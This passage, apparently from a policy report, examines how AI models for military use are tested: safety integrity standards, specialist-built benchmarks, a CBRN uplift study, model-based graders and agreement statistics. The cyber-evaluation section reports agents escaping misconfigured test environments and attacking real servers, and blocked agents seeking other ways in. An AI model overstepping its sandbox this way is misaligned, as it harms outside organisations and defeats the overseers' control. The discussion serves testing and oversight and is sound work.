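Khlaaf and Myers West argue that general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't meet these standards for military use. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against the requirements for its use, not vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence that it can help select targets. Red teaming has a similar weakness, because people can find many harmful outputs without defining what would count as harm in a given mission.

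Safety engineers also expect errors to accumulate. Suppose one model transcribes an intercepted phone call, another translates it and a third identifies the speaker, and each is right nine times in ten. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain is right only about 73% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West cite press reports that Israeli forces used such models on calls intercepted in Gaza, although the models were known to perform poorly in Arabic. Another Israeli algorithm reportedly estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were off or children who had none. That mistake had little to do with general-purpose models, and engineers doing a hazard analysis might have caught it by asking who would be missing from the data.

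The standards they have in mind are demanding. Engineers often express them as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in up to 10% of cases, and the highest in up to 0.01%. In a separate statement, Khlaaf says generative AI is often only about 50% accurate, and objects to its use for targeting even when it only advises a person. The 50% figure is too general to prove much, because accuracy varies greatly with the task and a wrong answer isn't always a safety failure. Her argument is stronger for uses where nobody can give a dependable failure rate.

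In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings calls for a moratorium on using generative AI to control or guide weapons until developers can model and predict its hallucinations. She distinguishes four levels of reasoning: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. Drones already have skills such as keeping their balance, and they can follow a mission's rules. The two higher levels involve judgement under uncertainty, which she thinks generative AI lacks.

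Her example is a factory that the United States bombed in Iraq in 1991. A sign outside, in English, identified it as a baby milk factory, while American officials said it made biological weapons. Whoever decided on the strike had to consider whether the sign was a trick, the factory had changed its use, or it might make both products. More examples of factories in the training data would not have answered those questions.

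Much of Cummings's numerical evidence is old. In one study she cites, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts, but that model came out in 2023, and current models are far better. The New Lines Institute (2026) accepts that benchmark scores have risen but argues that guarantees of reliability have not kept pace. It also argues that even the most capable models cannot yet operate safely without supervision where failures cause harm. Cummings's condition is also about predicting errors, so a model that hallucinates less often could still fail it.

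In her 2026 analysis, Cummings ranks uses of AI by the harm they could do and by their non-determinism, or how much their output varies for the same input. Weapons that use generative AI rank worst on both. Consistent output is not necessarily correct, because a trained image detector can give the same wrong answer every time. For AI in weapons generally, Cummings prefers strict testing to a ban, partly because the same technology runs home devices and plans aircraft routes. Weapons often act too fast for a person to supervise them, so she wants people to certify them before use.

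### Advice and human performance

Supporters of wider use reply that errors are more tolerable when AI advises than when it controls, because a person can catch them. The military standard partly reflects this view. It puts software that only informs a decision in a lower control category, so even where a mistake could kill, the software's criticality index can be 3 instead of 1. The team must still analyse the requirements and architecture and test for safety, but it does not have to analyse the detailed design and code.

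Porter and colleagues suggest moving from limited uses to riskier ones in a way modelled on how hospital doctors are trained. Developers train the system in all its skills, but the armed forces first certify only the least risky one, for use under supervision. Meanwhile the system records what it would have done with its other skills. As the evidence improves, it gets riskier tasks and less supervision.

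A lower category is justified only if the person can catch the error in practice. An analyst with an hour and a second source may notice that a translation is wrong. Someone who approves a target every 30 seconds, using only the model's summary, probably won't notice a mistake. Calling both systems "advisory" would hide this difference, so Khlaaf's objection to targeting advice is hard to dismiss.

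The other reply, which supporters of consumer testing also make about convoys, is to compare the system with what people do now. Suppose the depots' human drivers kill one person every two years. The driverless trucks, even with 5% of failures shared, would kill one every four years. Rejecting them because they miss Starr's limit would mean one more death every four years.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. For example, fifty self-driving trucks at a depot that run the same software might all stop recognising soldiers when the Army issues a new winter uniform, whereas fifty human drivers would rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Cummings adds that self-driving cars depend on remote human operators, so their safety record partly reflects human performance.

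These are good reasons to look beyond the average, but they don't justify keeping a more dangerous system indefinitely. The Army could reasonably replace its drivers if the trucks killed fewer people than the drivers did in the same depots, but it should first make the team fix the laser scanner's one-metre rule.

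## The case for tests written and graded by subject-matter specialists

A hazard analysis of a depot truck starts from the truck's known use, but a general-purpose language model has no single use to start from. The same model may be used to explain a supply regulation and to assess an enemy's missile force, and its developer may have planned for neither. Khlaaf and Myers West see this as a reason such models fall short of the standards for military use. Others see it as a reason to write a separate test for each mission. They want people who already do the work to write the tasks, decide what counts as a pass and grade the answers.

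Supporters of specialist-written and specialist-graded tests argue mainly that outsiders can't recognise a bad answer. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a false account of how a missile brigade leaves its base reads as smoothly as a true one. An analyst who has followed that brigade for years may notice at once that the account has the fuel trucks leaving in the wrong order.

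Existing benchmarks are of limited help. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, argues that general benchmarks measure how powerful a model is but not whether it can help an adversary attack a power grid. The company profits from specialised tests, but its point is fair. SALUTE and ARMOR 2025 are closer to military work, but they are based on doctrine, and an analyst can't look up in a manual whether a particular brigade will move tomorrow.

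### Building a mission-specific benchmark

Suppose an intelligence staff wants a language model to read each day's reports and warn a commander when a missile brigade is about to leave its base. The specialists first choose the capability to test. The commander needs an early warning and an accurate statement of the model's confidence, and both matter much more than good prose.

The specialists then break this capability into tasks they can score separately. The model has to pick the dozen relevant reports out of 60, detect when two of them repeat the same source, estimate how likely a move is, and write a short warning. Separate scores might show the developer that the model picks the right reports but counts one source twice, while a single overall score would show only that the warnings were poor.

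Writing realistic items takes the most work. Each item here is one day's file of reports. Real files contain misspelled place names, late reports and sometimes a message the enemy meant to be intercepted. Specialists can build items from past cases whose outcome they know, which protects the test from their own mistaken beliefs. If every analyst wrongly believes the brigade never moves in winter, invented items will reward a model for making the same mistake. Famous cases are unsuitable because the model's training data may include their outcomes.

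The brigade stays put on most days, so most of the files should come from days when no move is near. Suppose the specialists write 200 files, of which 40 come just before a move. As with the launcher detector, counting correct answers would reward a model that never warned. The specialists might instead deduct five points for a missed move and one for a false alarm. A model that never warned would then lose 200 points, and one that always warned would lose 160. The specialists might also fail any model that cites a report that doesn't exist. They should set these rules before they see any answers, because they may be tempted to lower the standard for an impressive model.

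Experienced analysts and trainees then work through the same files in the time they would have on a normal day. If the experienced analysts lose 90 points on average and the trainees lose 130, a model that loses 100 does better than the average trainee but worse than the average experienced analyst. Comparing the two groups also helps check the test. If trainees did as well as experienced analysts, the test would probably be measuring something other than skill at the job, such as reading speed.

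Finally, the testers have to keep the items secret so that no later model trains on them. They therefore run the model on a network the developer can't see and report only the scores. A developer could still submit 50 versions and keep the one that happened to score best, so the testers should also limit the number of attempts.

### Mystic Depot

Two Washington research organisations say the Pentagon has too few tests of this kind. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a shared benchmarking hub led by CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology.

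In March 2026, DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, asked companies to help build something similar, called Mystic Depot. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), they want a method for making benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work, and an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a model the tasks and records and scores its answers. The harness must work with any company's model, including on networks with no outside connection.

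The government would define the criteria, and companies would propose how to turn them into tests. Much of what ExecutiveGov lists matches the steps for the missile benchmark, from choosing capabilities to setting scoring rules. The request also calls for baselines from open models, which anyone can download and run. Because a downloaded model doesn't change, a rise in its score from 60% on this year's questions to 75% on next year's would mean the questions had become easier.

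The harness must let specialists compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Peck, in Military Times, quotes DIU as wanting to know "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". That standard is demanding because people can introduce errors as well as fix them. Suppose the model judges 80% of the missile files correctly, and analysts change a tenth of its correct answers to wrong ones and fix a quarter of its mistakes. Together they get 77% right, less than the model alone. To beat the model, the analysts would have to fix more than 40% of its mistakes.

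DIU also wants the harness to simulate operational stress and failing networks repeatably. Specialists would have to decide which stresses and failures to simulate for each mission. For example, half the reports might arrive six hours late in the missile warning test, and the connection might drop just after the sergeant types her question in the document assistant test.

The government intends to use one test harness in many programmes. That makes sense for the software, which does much the same job whatever the questions are, but the questions will be harder to share. Doctors on a hospital ship, for example, cannot judge a model for triage by testing it on missile warnings.

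Companies had until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after the request came out. By early October, neither office appeared to have announced a contract. The Pentagon was already familiar with the idea of a harness, since *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) had reported on one to the operational test office 18 months earlier.

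### A civilian platform with withheld data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has made more progress on a smaller project. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported its launch in July. Under NIST's (2026) rules, an organisation with specialist knowledge can submit a dataset that nobody else has and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the withheld data and publishes the scores. The organisation learns how leading models do on its own kind of work, and the developers never get the data to train on.

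The platform opened with three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a 641-trial test on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons) and a 10,000-trial test on checking variations in the human genome. The third test has 3,000 trials and asks a model to recognise public safety events from video frames. In a specification dated May 2026, NIST names a "task champion" for this test and scores it with a weighted cost function. For example, the weights let the people who set the test count a missed fire more heavily than a false alarm, much as the missile specialists did.

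The first scores show why specialists have to interpret results, though they show little about current models because they come from a single example model released in autumn 2025. According to NIST's *AITE Test Results*, the model had an average error rate of 0.56 on the genome test. If that is a plain average of the two kinds of error, as the name suggests, the model did slightly worse than guessing, which would score 0.50. On quantum dots, it had a mean squared error of 0.27. Most people couldn't tell whether that is excellent or useless, so somebody who tunes these devices has to say how large an error a laboratory can tolerate.

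According to NIST's *FAQs*, nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, which might allow some generalisation. It also plans to make the platform secure enough for sensitive but unclassified operational data. A fire service could then use it, but the missile files would have to stay on a classified network.

### What 67 experts found about weapons planning

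Specialists can also grade what people do with a model's help. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, one of the largest studies of its kind. Amazon staff and a contractor tested whether an unreleased model would help non-experts plan an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The people without the model had an ordinary search engine.

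The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants. For three of the four fields, participants had passed at least one college course in the subject but had not completed a major or minor in it. The researchers excluded complete novices from those fields because they could hardly act on technical advice, and experts because they wouldn't need it. They then divided the participants into three groups.

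| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the model |
| Control | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Took no part |
| Treatment | Wrote a plan with the model | Took no part |

The researchers compared plans written with the model from the start to plans written without it. They also compared the crossover group's plans before and after revision. The second comparison is weaker because nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the four extra hours of work.

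The graders included 46 technical experts, with 11 or 12 for each field. Each needed to have a doctorate in the field or be well on the way to one, have specific expertise in such weapons or, for radiological and nuclear plans, have done decades of technical work at a reactor. A panel of 32 operational experts judged whether an attacker could carry out the non-scientific parts of a plan without getting caught. They needed a doctorate or substantial published research on the methods of terrorists and other violent groups, or significant experience, typically ten years or more, in relevant military, intelligence or police work. The panels overlapped, which presumably explains the paper's total of 67 experts.

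Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan. If their scores differed too much, for example by three points or more on an 11-point scale, another expert also graded the plan, so each plan received four to six gradings. The graders didn't know who had used the model, and facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. Graders scored each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so an early mistake didn't lower all the later scores.

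The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The difference had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, since with enough comparisons some differences will appear by chance. It also had to be at least 10% of the scale, which ruled out improvements too small to matter. Both conditions had to hold for writing new plans and for revising old ones.

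Graders rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's for 19% to 69% of the plans made with its help, depending on the field. But the researchers found material uplift only for radiological plans. If the experts had graded only the model's instruction, all four fields would have looked alarming. The comparison with a search engine showed that expert-level advice often gave people no material advantage.

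Even the radiological result is not clear-cut, because the rule required uplift in both comparisons and the text reports a significant technical improvement only for people who used the model from the start. The researchers also took some other thresholds from records of real plots, and a few of those thresholds are based on only three or four cases. The technical and operational panels sometimes gave very different estimates for the same group of plans, so the results depend partly on which experts a study recruits.

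Amazon added training data and changed its content filters to address the radiological problem. According to Gupta and colleagues, a second round of tests found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The company and its contractor themselves set the standard, ran the study and reported that the fix had worked. Nobody carried out the plans, so the graders had to predict what would have happened. A trial in a physical laboratory can check some harmless steps directly.

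### When a test reaches the real world

Cyber tests carry a different risk because the model acts on computers instead of writing a plan. Several cyber evaluations in 2026 reached real organisations because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as ad hoc.

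In a typical cyber evaluation, testers build a practice network and ask the model to break into a machine on it. If they give the fictional target a real company's name and someone leaves a connection to the internet open, the model may find the real company's server and attack it while following the testers' instructions.

An expert hacker could write an excellent task and overlook both mistakes. The team therefore also needs a network engineer who controls every route out of the environment, and someone who knows how AI agents behave when they get stuck. An agent that is blocked may look for another way in when a person may just report that the test is broken. Before the evaluation starts, people who didn't build the environment should try to escape from it. During the test, someone who understands what the agent is doing needs to watch it and have the authority to stop it.

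Mystic Depot's harness will also need subject-matter specialists, because DIU wants it to attack models automatically and to work on classified networks. A misconfigured test on those networks could damage systems that analysts rely on, and secrecy would make the problem harder for outsiders to notice.

### Cost, scarce experts and ageing questions

All this takes a lot of expert time. Going by the size of the groups, the participants in the Amazon study produced about 700 plans, which means at least 2,800 gradings. At an hour each, the grading would take one person about a year and a half. Few agencies could do this for every new model.

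Supporters reply that most missions need something simpler, and that much of the work is done only once. Suppose each of the 200 missile files takes four hours to write and a second specialist an hour to check. To set the human baseline, 20 analysts each work through 20 files, at half an hour per file. Two specialists grade every answer, each spending ten minutes on it.

- Writing and checking the files takes 1,000 hours.
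- The analysts spend 200 hours on the baseline, and grading their 400 answers takes about 133.
- Grading one model's 200 answers takes about 67 hours.

The first model therefore takes about 1,400 hours to test, but each later one takes only 67. An agency that tested ten models would average about 200 hours per model. It could also get the scores within days of receiving a new model, whereas an operational test must wait until a unit is available.

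The shortage of experts with security clearances is harder to overcome. If only five people know the brigade well, writing and checking the files will take each of them five weeks. They can't watch the brigade closely during that time, and their commander may reasonably decide that watching it is more important than working on the files.

One answer is to save those five people for work only they can do. Retired analysts could write unclassified files about an imaginary brigade to test general skills, such as noticing that two reports share a source. The current experts would then add a smaller set of secret files based on the real brigade's habits. Some agencies might leave the technical work to a company. Scale AI describes an arrangement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which the company builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government supplies the specialists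 and interprets the results. This saves time, but the specialists still need to approve every scoring rule, because a company's engineers may prefer tasks that are easy to score over those that matter most. Gupta and colleagues suggest using AI for first-round grading, which would help only if its scores matched the experts' scores.

Questions also go out of date quickly. If the brigade buys new vehicles or changes its routine, an answer that was right in spring may be wrong by autumn. Models also improve until they all score near the top, and then the test no longer shows which is better. Gupta and colleagues expect to adjust their scoring rules, thresholds and scenarios as models become more capable. NIST intends to add harder tasks for the same reason.

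Supporters would replace some of the questions regularly and keep the rest, so that testers could still compare new models with old ones. For example, the specialists could replace 50 of the 200 missile files every three months. Each round would take about 250 hours, so a year's replacements would take 1,000 hours, as long as writing the original set. That much work is easy to justify for a system whose warning could save a city, but much harder to justify for a tool that drafts routine summaries. An agency that can't replace its questions should at least print the date they were written beside every score.

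## Whether expert judgement can be automated

If an agency tested a new model on the missile files every month, its specialists would spend about 800 hours a year grading the answers. A model-based grader could do the work overnight. Supporters of automation therefore want experts to write down their standards once and let a model apply them.

Sceptics doubt that experts can write down everything that informs their judgement. An analyst who has followed the brigade for years may sense that a warning is wrong before she can say why, much as OpenAI's testers felt that the sycophantic update was off without naming the fault. If she can't state the rule, the grader's instructions won't include it.

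### Rubrics, juries and graders

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, usually with points for each. To write one for missile warnings, specialists would compare good and bad warnings, note what made the good ones better, and split this into items that a grader can check one at a time. An item such as "States that reports 14 and 31 come from the same source" is specific enough to check, while "Handles sources well" is too vague.

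The specialists then weight the items. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of military planning written mostly by Scale AI staff, gives nine points for a conclusion the analysis fails without and two for a useful nuance, and takes off nine for a grave mistake. Each item has to make sense to a grader who hasn't read the file.

In an expert jury, several specialists grade the same answers independently, ideally without knowing who or what wrote them. Testers measure how far the jurors agree, then combine their scores or ask a senior expert to settle the differences. A jury grades more reliably than a single expert. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, a single professor's grades scored 0.58 and the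 average of all 17 scored 0.96. Test teams can borrow the procedure from two published studies that O'Brien points to, one of them by the BBC, which include their jury questions and scoring methods.

A model-based grader receives the rubric and an answer, and returns a verdict on each rubric item, preferably with the passage it relied on. Before using it, developers run it on answers that experts have already graded and adjust its instructions until its verdicts match the experts' as closely as possible. They then check it on a separate set of answers and freeze the version.

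A fixed standard makes a grader more consistent. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had two models referee 378 moves in a crisis game twice, with the dice rolls fixed. When the models adjusted a number from the rulebook, the second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When they chose the number themselves, it changed 14% to 16%. Epstein measured only whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct.

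### What an agreement figure means

Suppose two experts grade 200 warnings. Each passes 160 of them (80%), and they agree on 170 (85%). Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who each passed 80% of the warnings at random would also agree on most of them. Kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

- Both would pass a warning by chance in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases.
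- Both would fail it by chance in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so chance agreement is 68%.
- Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.53.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts' kappa of 0.53 is mediocre because they each fail 40 warnings but agree on only 25 of them.

If each expert passed half the warnings, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa becomes unstable when nearly every answer gets the same rating, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports for two annotators who rated a model's summaries of legal issues. Testers should therefore publish the pass rates and raw agreement alongside kappa.

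A grader that makes few mistakes can still distort a comparison. Suppose it passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and that one model is correct 90% of the time and another 80%. The grader would pass 88.5% of the first model's answers and 82% of the second's, so a 10-point gap would appear as 6.5 points.

- The better model scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%.
- The worse model scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%.

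The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5. By the standard used earlier for A/B tests, testers would need about 460 answers from each model to detect it reliably, instead of about 200. If they know the grader's error rates, they can recover the true scores by subtracting 0.30 from each measured score and dividing the result by 0.65.

That correction fails if the error rates differ between models. Suppose the worse model writes so persuasively that the grader passes 65% of its wrong answers. It then scores 89%, higher than the better model. O'Brien warns that a machine-graded score reflects the grader's errors as well as the system's.

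Graders can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a grader's verdicts with two people's on answers to questions about statutes. The grader agreed with them on 88.3% of the answers but failed 15% of those they passed, in some cases because a correct answer was short on detail. The tested model scored 62% by the grader's verdicts and would have scored 72% by the people's. Both people were among the paper's authors and had the official answers in front of them, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the grader would agree with lawyers.

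### Distilling experts' reasoning

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the fullest cases for automation. All five authors belong to Forum AI, and two also have university affiliations. Forum AI builds automated graders based on expert judgement and wants to extend them to healthcare, defence and finance. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, and the same caution applies to Forum AI's evaluation of its own grader.

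The team spent several hundred hours interviewing experts in several fields, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. Interviewers showed them real AI answers, then asked what they had noticed in each, how it compared with others, and what would have changed their verdict. These questions reveal knowledge that people use without thinking about it, which asking for general principles would probably miss.

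A small in-house group turned the recurring steps into written standards with examples. Other experts, most of whom had not helped write the standards, used them to label answers. When these experts kept disagreeing over a standard, the team rewrote it. Engineers then adjusted the grader to match the experts' labels, without changing the standards to suit the grader.

The team tested the method on how chatbots report the news. For each source that a chatbot cited, the grader chose one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagged outlets under state control. To judge neutrality, the grader followed a flowchart that began with the user's question, since someone who asks for a one-sided argument should get one. If an answer failed the neutrality test, the grader then checked it for political lean. Two experts labelled each test set, and a senior expert resolved their disagreements.

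The table gives the results on answers that the team did not use to develop the grader. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. F1 combines the share of the grader's labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels that the grader found.

| Standard | Experts with each other (alpha) | Grader with the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
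| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so 0.86 and 0.72 can't be compared directly. On neutrality, the grader matched the settled verdict about 86% of the time. Because roughly 60% of answers failed, that is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.70, close to the level of agreement among the experts. On political lean, agreement among the experts was below the team's minimum of 0.67.

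The grader was weaker on whole answers. Its overall scores for sourcing correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.37. The paper gives no results for factual accuracy, the third standard and the one a commander would probably care about most.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their grader with two AI coding agents that had written their own rubrics. The expert-guided grader reached a kappa of 0.79 at spotting bad sources, while the agents reached 0.30 and 0.03. The team concludes that a capable model can't work out expert standards on its own. But the agents had no access to the standards or the experts' labels, so they had to guess what the experts meant by a bad source. Giving an ordinary model the finished standards would be a fairer test and show how much the adjustment adds.

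News sourcing is also an easy subject for this method, because anyone can look up who owns an outlet and the experts largely agreed on the categories. The results support using written standards for that kind of classification, but they are weak evidence that a grader could tell a sound missile warning from one that is merely plausible. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that each new subject needs its own experts and standards.

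They also rely on the view, from psychological research, that expert intuition is trustworthy only where people can practise and learn from feedback. They suggest that intelligence analysis may meet this condition. Some of it may, but an analyst who warns of an enemy move that never happens may not find out whether she was wrong or the enemy changed its plans.

### Graders against planners

O'Brien would let a model grade recall and list tasks, which have exactly one correct answer. She suggests that human experts may be better at grading summarising, reasoning and resolving ambiguity. The planning test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues partly contradicts this division.

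Each of its ten scenarios gives a model ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis. The model has to write a mission analysis, in which a staff sets out the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the analyses. Four qualified military planners and a model-based grader then marked the same 190 items.

The planners' kappa with one another was 0.42, and they split two against two on 26 items. On the other 164, the grader agreed with the majority 78% of the time, a kappa of 0.54. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, because a majority is steadier than any one planner. Measured against the majority of the other three planners, each planner averaged 0.52 and the grader 0.46. The researchers had also used these verdicts to choose the grader's instructions, which probably raised its scores a little. *PRBench* (2025), on professional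 reasoning, also reports similar agreement for experts and graders, at 0.59 between experts and about 0.60 for the two best graders.

The planning grader did about as well on items that required inference as on facts stated in a document. By O'Brien's reasoning, it should have done worse on the inference items. The grader probably did as well because the experts had already made the inference when they wrote the item, so it only had to recognise the conclusion in the brief. But a brief gets no credit for a good idea that the experts didn't think of.

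The grader did badly on the gravest mistakes, which testers most need to judge correctly. Of 22 items testing for these mistakes, the majority of planners found the mistake in two and the grader found it in ten (kappa = 0.21). The wording was partly to blame, since "pass" confusingly meant that the mistake was present, and 22 items is a small sample.

*WARBENCH* (2026) extends rubrics to the law of armed conflict. Three military law experts turned principles such as proportionality into checklists for a grader. A checklist can establish whether a model considered both the patients in a clinic and the military value of a launcher. It is harder to decide whether the model weighed them properly, especially in a case unlike the precedents.

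### Doctors and lawyers

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with physicians on five grading tasks. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were close, for example within one point on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Answers to grade | Physicians with each other | Best of three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
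| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Step-by-step diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions on how to manage a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

No model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and a hospital couldn't have guessed which model to use for each task. On diagnostic reasoning, the three models graded the same answers, and the average scores they gave were 57%, 59% and 74%.

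Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its performance improved on every task, and on three its scores agreed with the physicians' scores at least as closely as the physicians' scores agreed with each other. This is encouraging for a military unit with few experts, particularly as the model can run on a hospital's own computers. But the model also learned the preferences and biases of the physicians who scored the cases.

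Their study also raises doubts about the rubrics. After reading about 40 words of a difficult case, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions 42% of the time. A rubric that rewards this may be measuring good guesses, and closer agreement between graders wouldn't fix that problem.

Automated graders do best on plain behaviour. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether a model gives in to pressure from a simulated patient. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on this (kappa 0.94), and a panel of three models agreed with them just as well. But the panel never used the label "avoidance", a rarer kind of failure that one clinician found in 5 of the 95 conversations and the other in 10.

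Model-based graders may also be too lenient when a model should admit that it lacks information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the stricter clinician approved 52% of 50 answers, and four model-based graders approved between 14 and 32 percentage points more. Using several graders didn't help, because they all erred in the same direction. The difference was smaller compared with a more lenient clinician. This matters for the document assistant, whose worst fault in the invented trial was answering questions that the files didn't cover.

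AI graders seem better at identifying the best system than at ranking the others. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers. Buckley and colleagues found no such systematic bias in the models they tested, so each grader needs to be checked separately.

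Lawyers can disagree widely when they grade the same work. Nagl cites a study in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German practice law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. In *BenGER* (2026), an automated grader's average score was almost identical to that of the human reviewers, but the reviewers typically differed from one another by 23.9 points on the raw scale, a range that a model can easily fall within.

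*LEXam* (2025) uses a stricter test. It leaves out one of three legal experts and checks whether the grader's scores are closer than that expert's to the average of the other two. A group of models passed. But the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.49 on weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, so the test was not very hard to pass.

Some disagreement between experts is reasonable, and automation can hide it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared how three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. On ten answers, everyone gave similar scores. On the contested ones, one examiner differed from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that examiner's reading. On an intelligence staff, the lone dissenter may be right, and an automated grader adjusted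 to match the majority would mark down a model for agreeing with the dissenter.

### Which tasks a machine can grade

On this evidence, a model-based grader can mark answers to questions that have one correct answer in a known source, such as the storage distance in the current manual. It can also identify clear behaviour, such as giving in to a user, and check for points that experts have listed in advance. Specialists should still regrade a random sample whenever the grader or the tested model changes, because the error rates may change too.

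People should still grade possible fatal errors, conflicts between documents, questions to which the model should have answered "I don't know", and good answers that the rubric doesn't cover. Nagl found no study that had tested automated graders of legal answers on defensible alternatives to the reference solution, and recommends using such graders in exams only to assist an examiner who reads every script.

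When an intelligence staff compares models, it might have specialists read only the missile warnings that the grader marks as dangerous, plus 40 of the others chosen at random. Reading those 40 would take about 13 hours, compared with 67 for all 200. The sample would give a fair estimate of the grader's ordinary errors, but could easily miss a rare and serious error.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues call for experts to rate whole briefs against the original documents to find out whether a higher rubric score means a better plan. They also want to include some human-written briefs for comparison.

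The missile files would allow a stronger test, because the specialists know what the brigade did next. Some specialists would write the rubric, and others who had never seen it would judge each warning as a whole. Testers would add sound warnings that reach the right conclusion in a way the rubric doesn't list, and fluent ones that contain a fatal mistake. The grader would have to rank the warnings about as well as an additional expert could, and catch the planted mistakes without raising many false alarms. To be reasonably sure that it misses fewer than one fatal mistake in 20, testers would need it to catch about 60 out of 60. The planners who checked the MA-Bench grader found only two mistakes of the gravest kind.

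## Whether test results hold in the field, and how much testing is enough

A test covers only some conditions, and each only a limited number of times. If the grader for missile warnings caught all 60 planted mistakes, testers could be fairly sure that it misses fewer than one in 20 mistakes of that kind. They would know much less about how it would handle next year's model or warnings about a different enemy.

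People in a hurry to deploy a system conclude from this that only use in the field can really test it, so deployment should come soon. Others conclude that deployment should wait until the tests are more like conditions in the field. Past cases give some support to both views.

### Why a good result may not carry over

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data the model processes in use. Suppose the launcher detector finds 95% of launchers in desert but only 60% in forest. It would find 91.5% of the launchers in a test set with 90% in desert and 10% in forest. In a campaign with 10% in desert and 90% in forest, the same software would find 63.5%.

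Sensors also cause field results to differ from test results. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) points out that most current models process a given input in a fixed way, but inputs in the field include noise, gaps and readings from faulty equipment. Theory doesn't yet explain well how models behave with such data, and their failures are often surprising.

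A model can also do well because it saw the test questions during training. Suppose its training data included 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions. If it gets all 30 right, along with 42 of the other 70, it scores 72%, but it would score about 60% on new questions. At a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a CDAO official said her office tried to let companies use its test tools but didn't share the test data.

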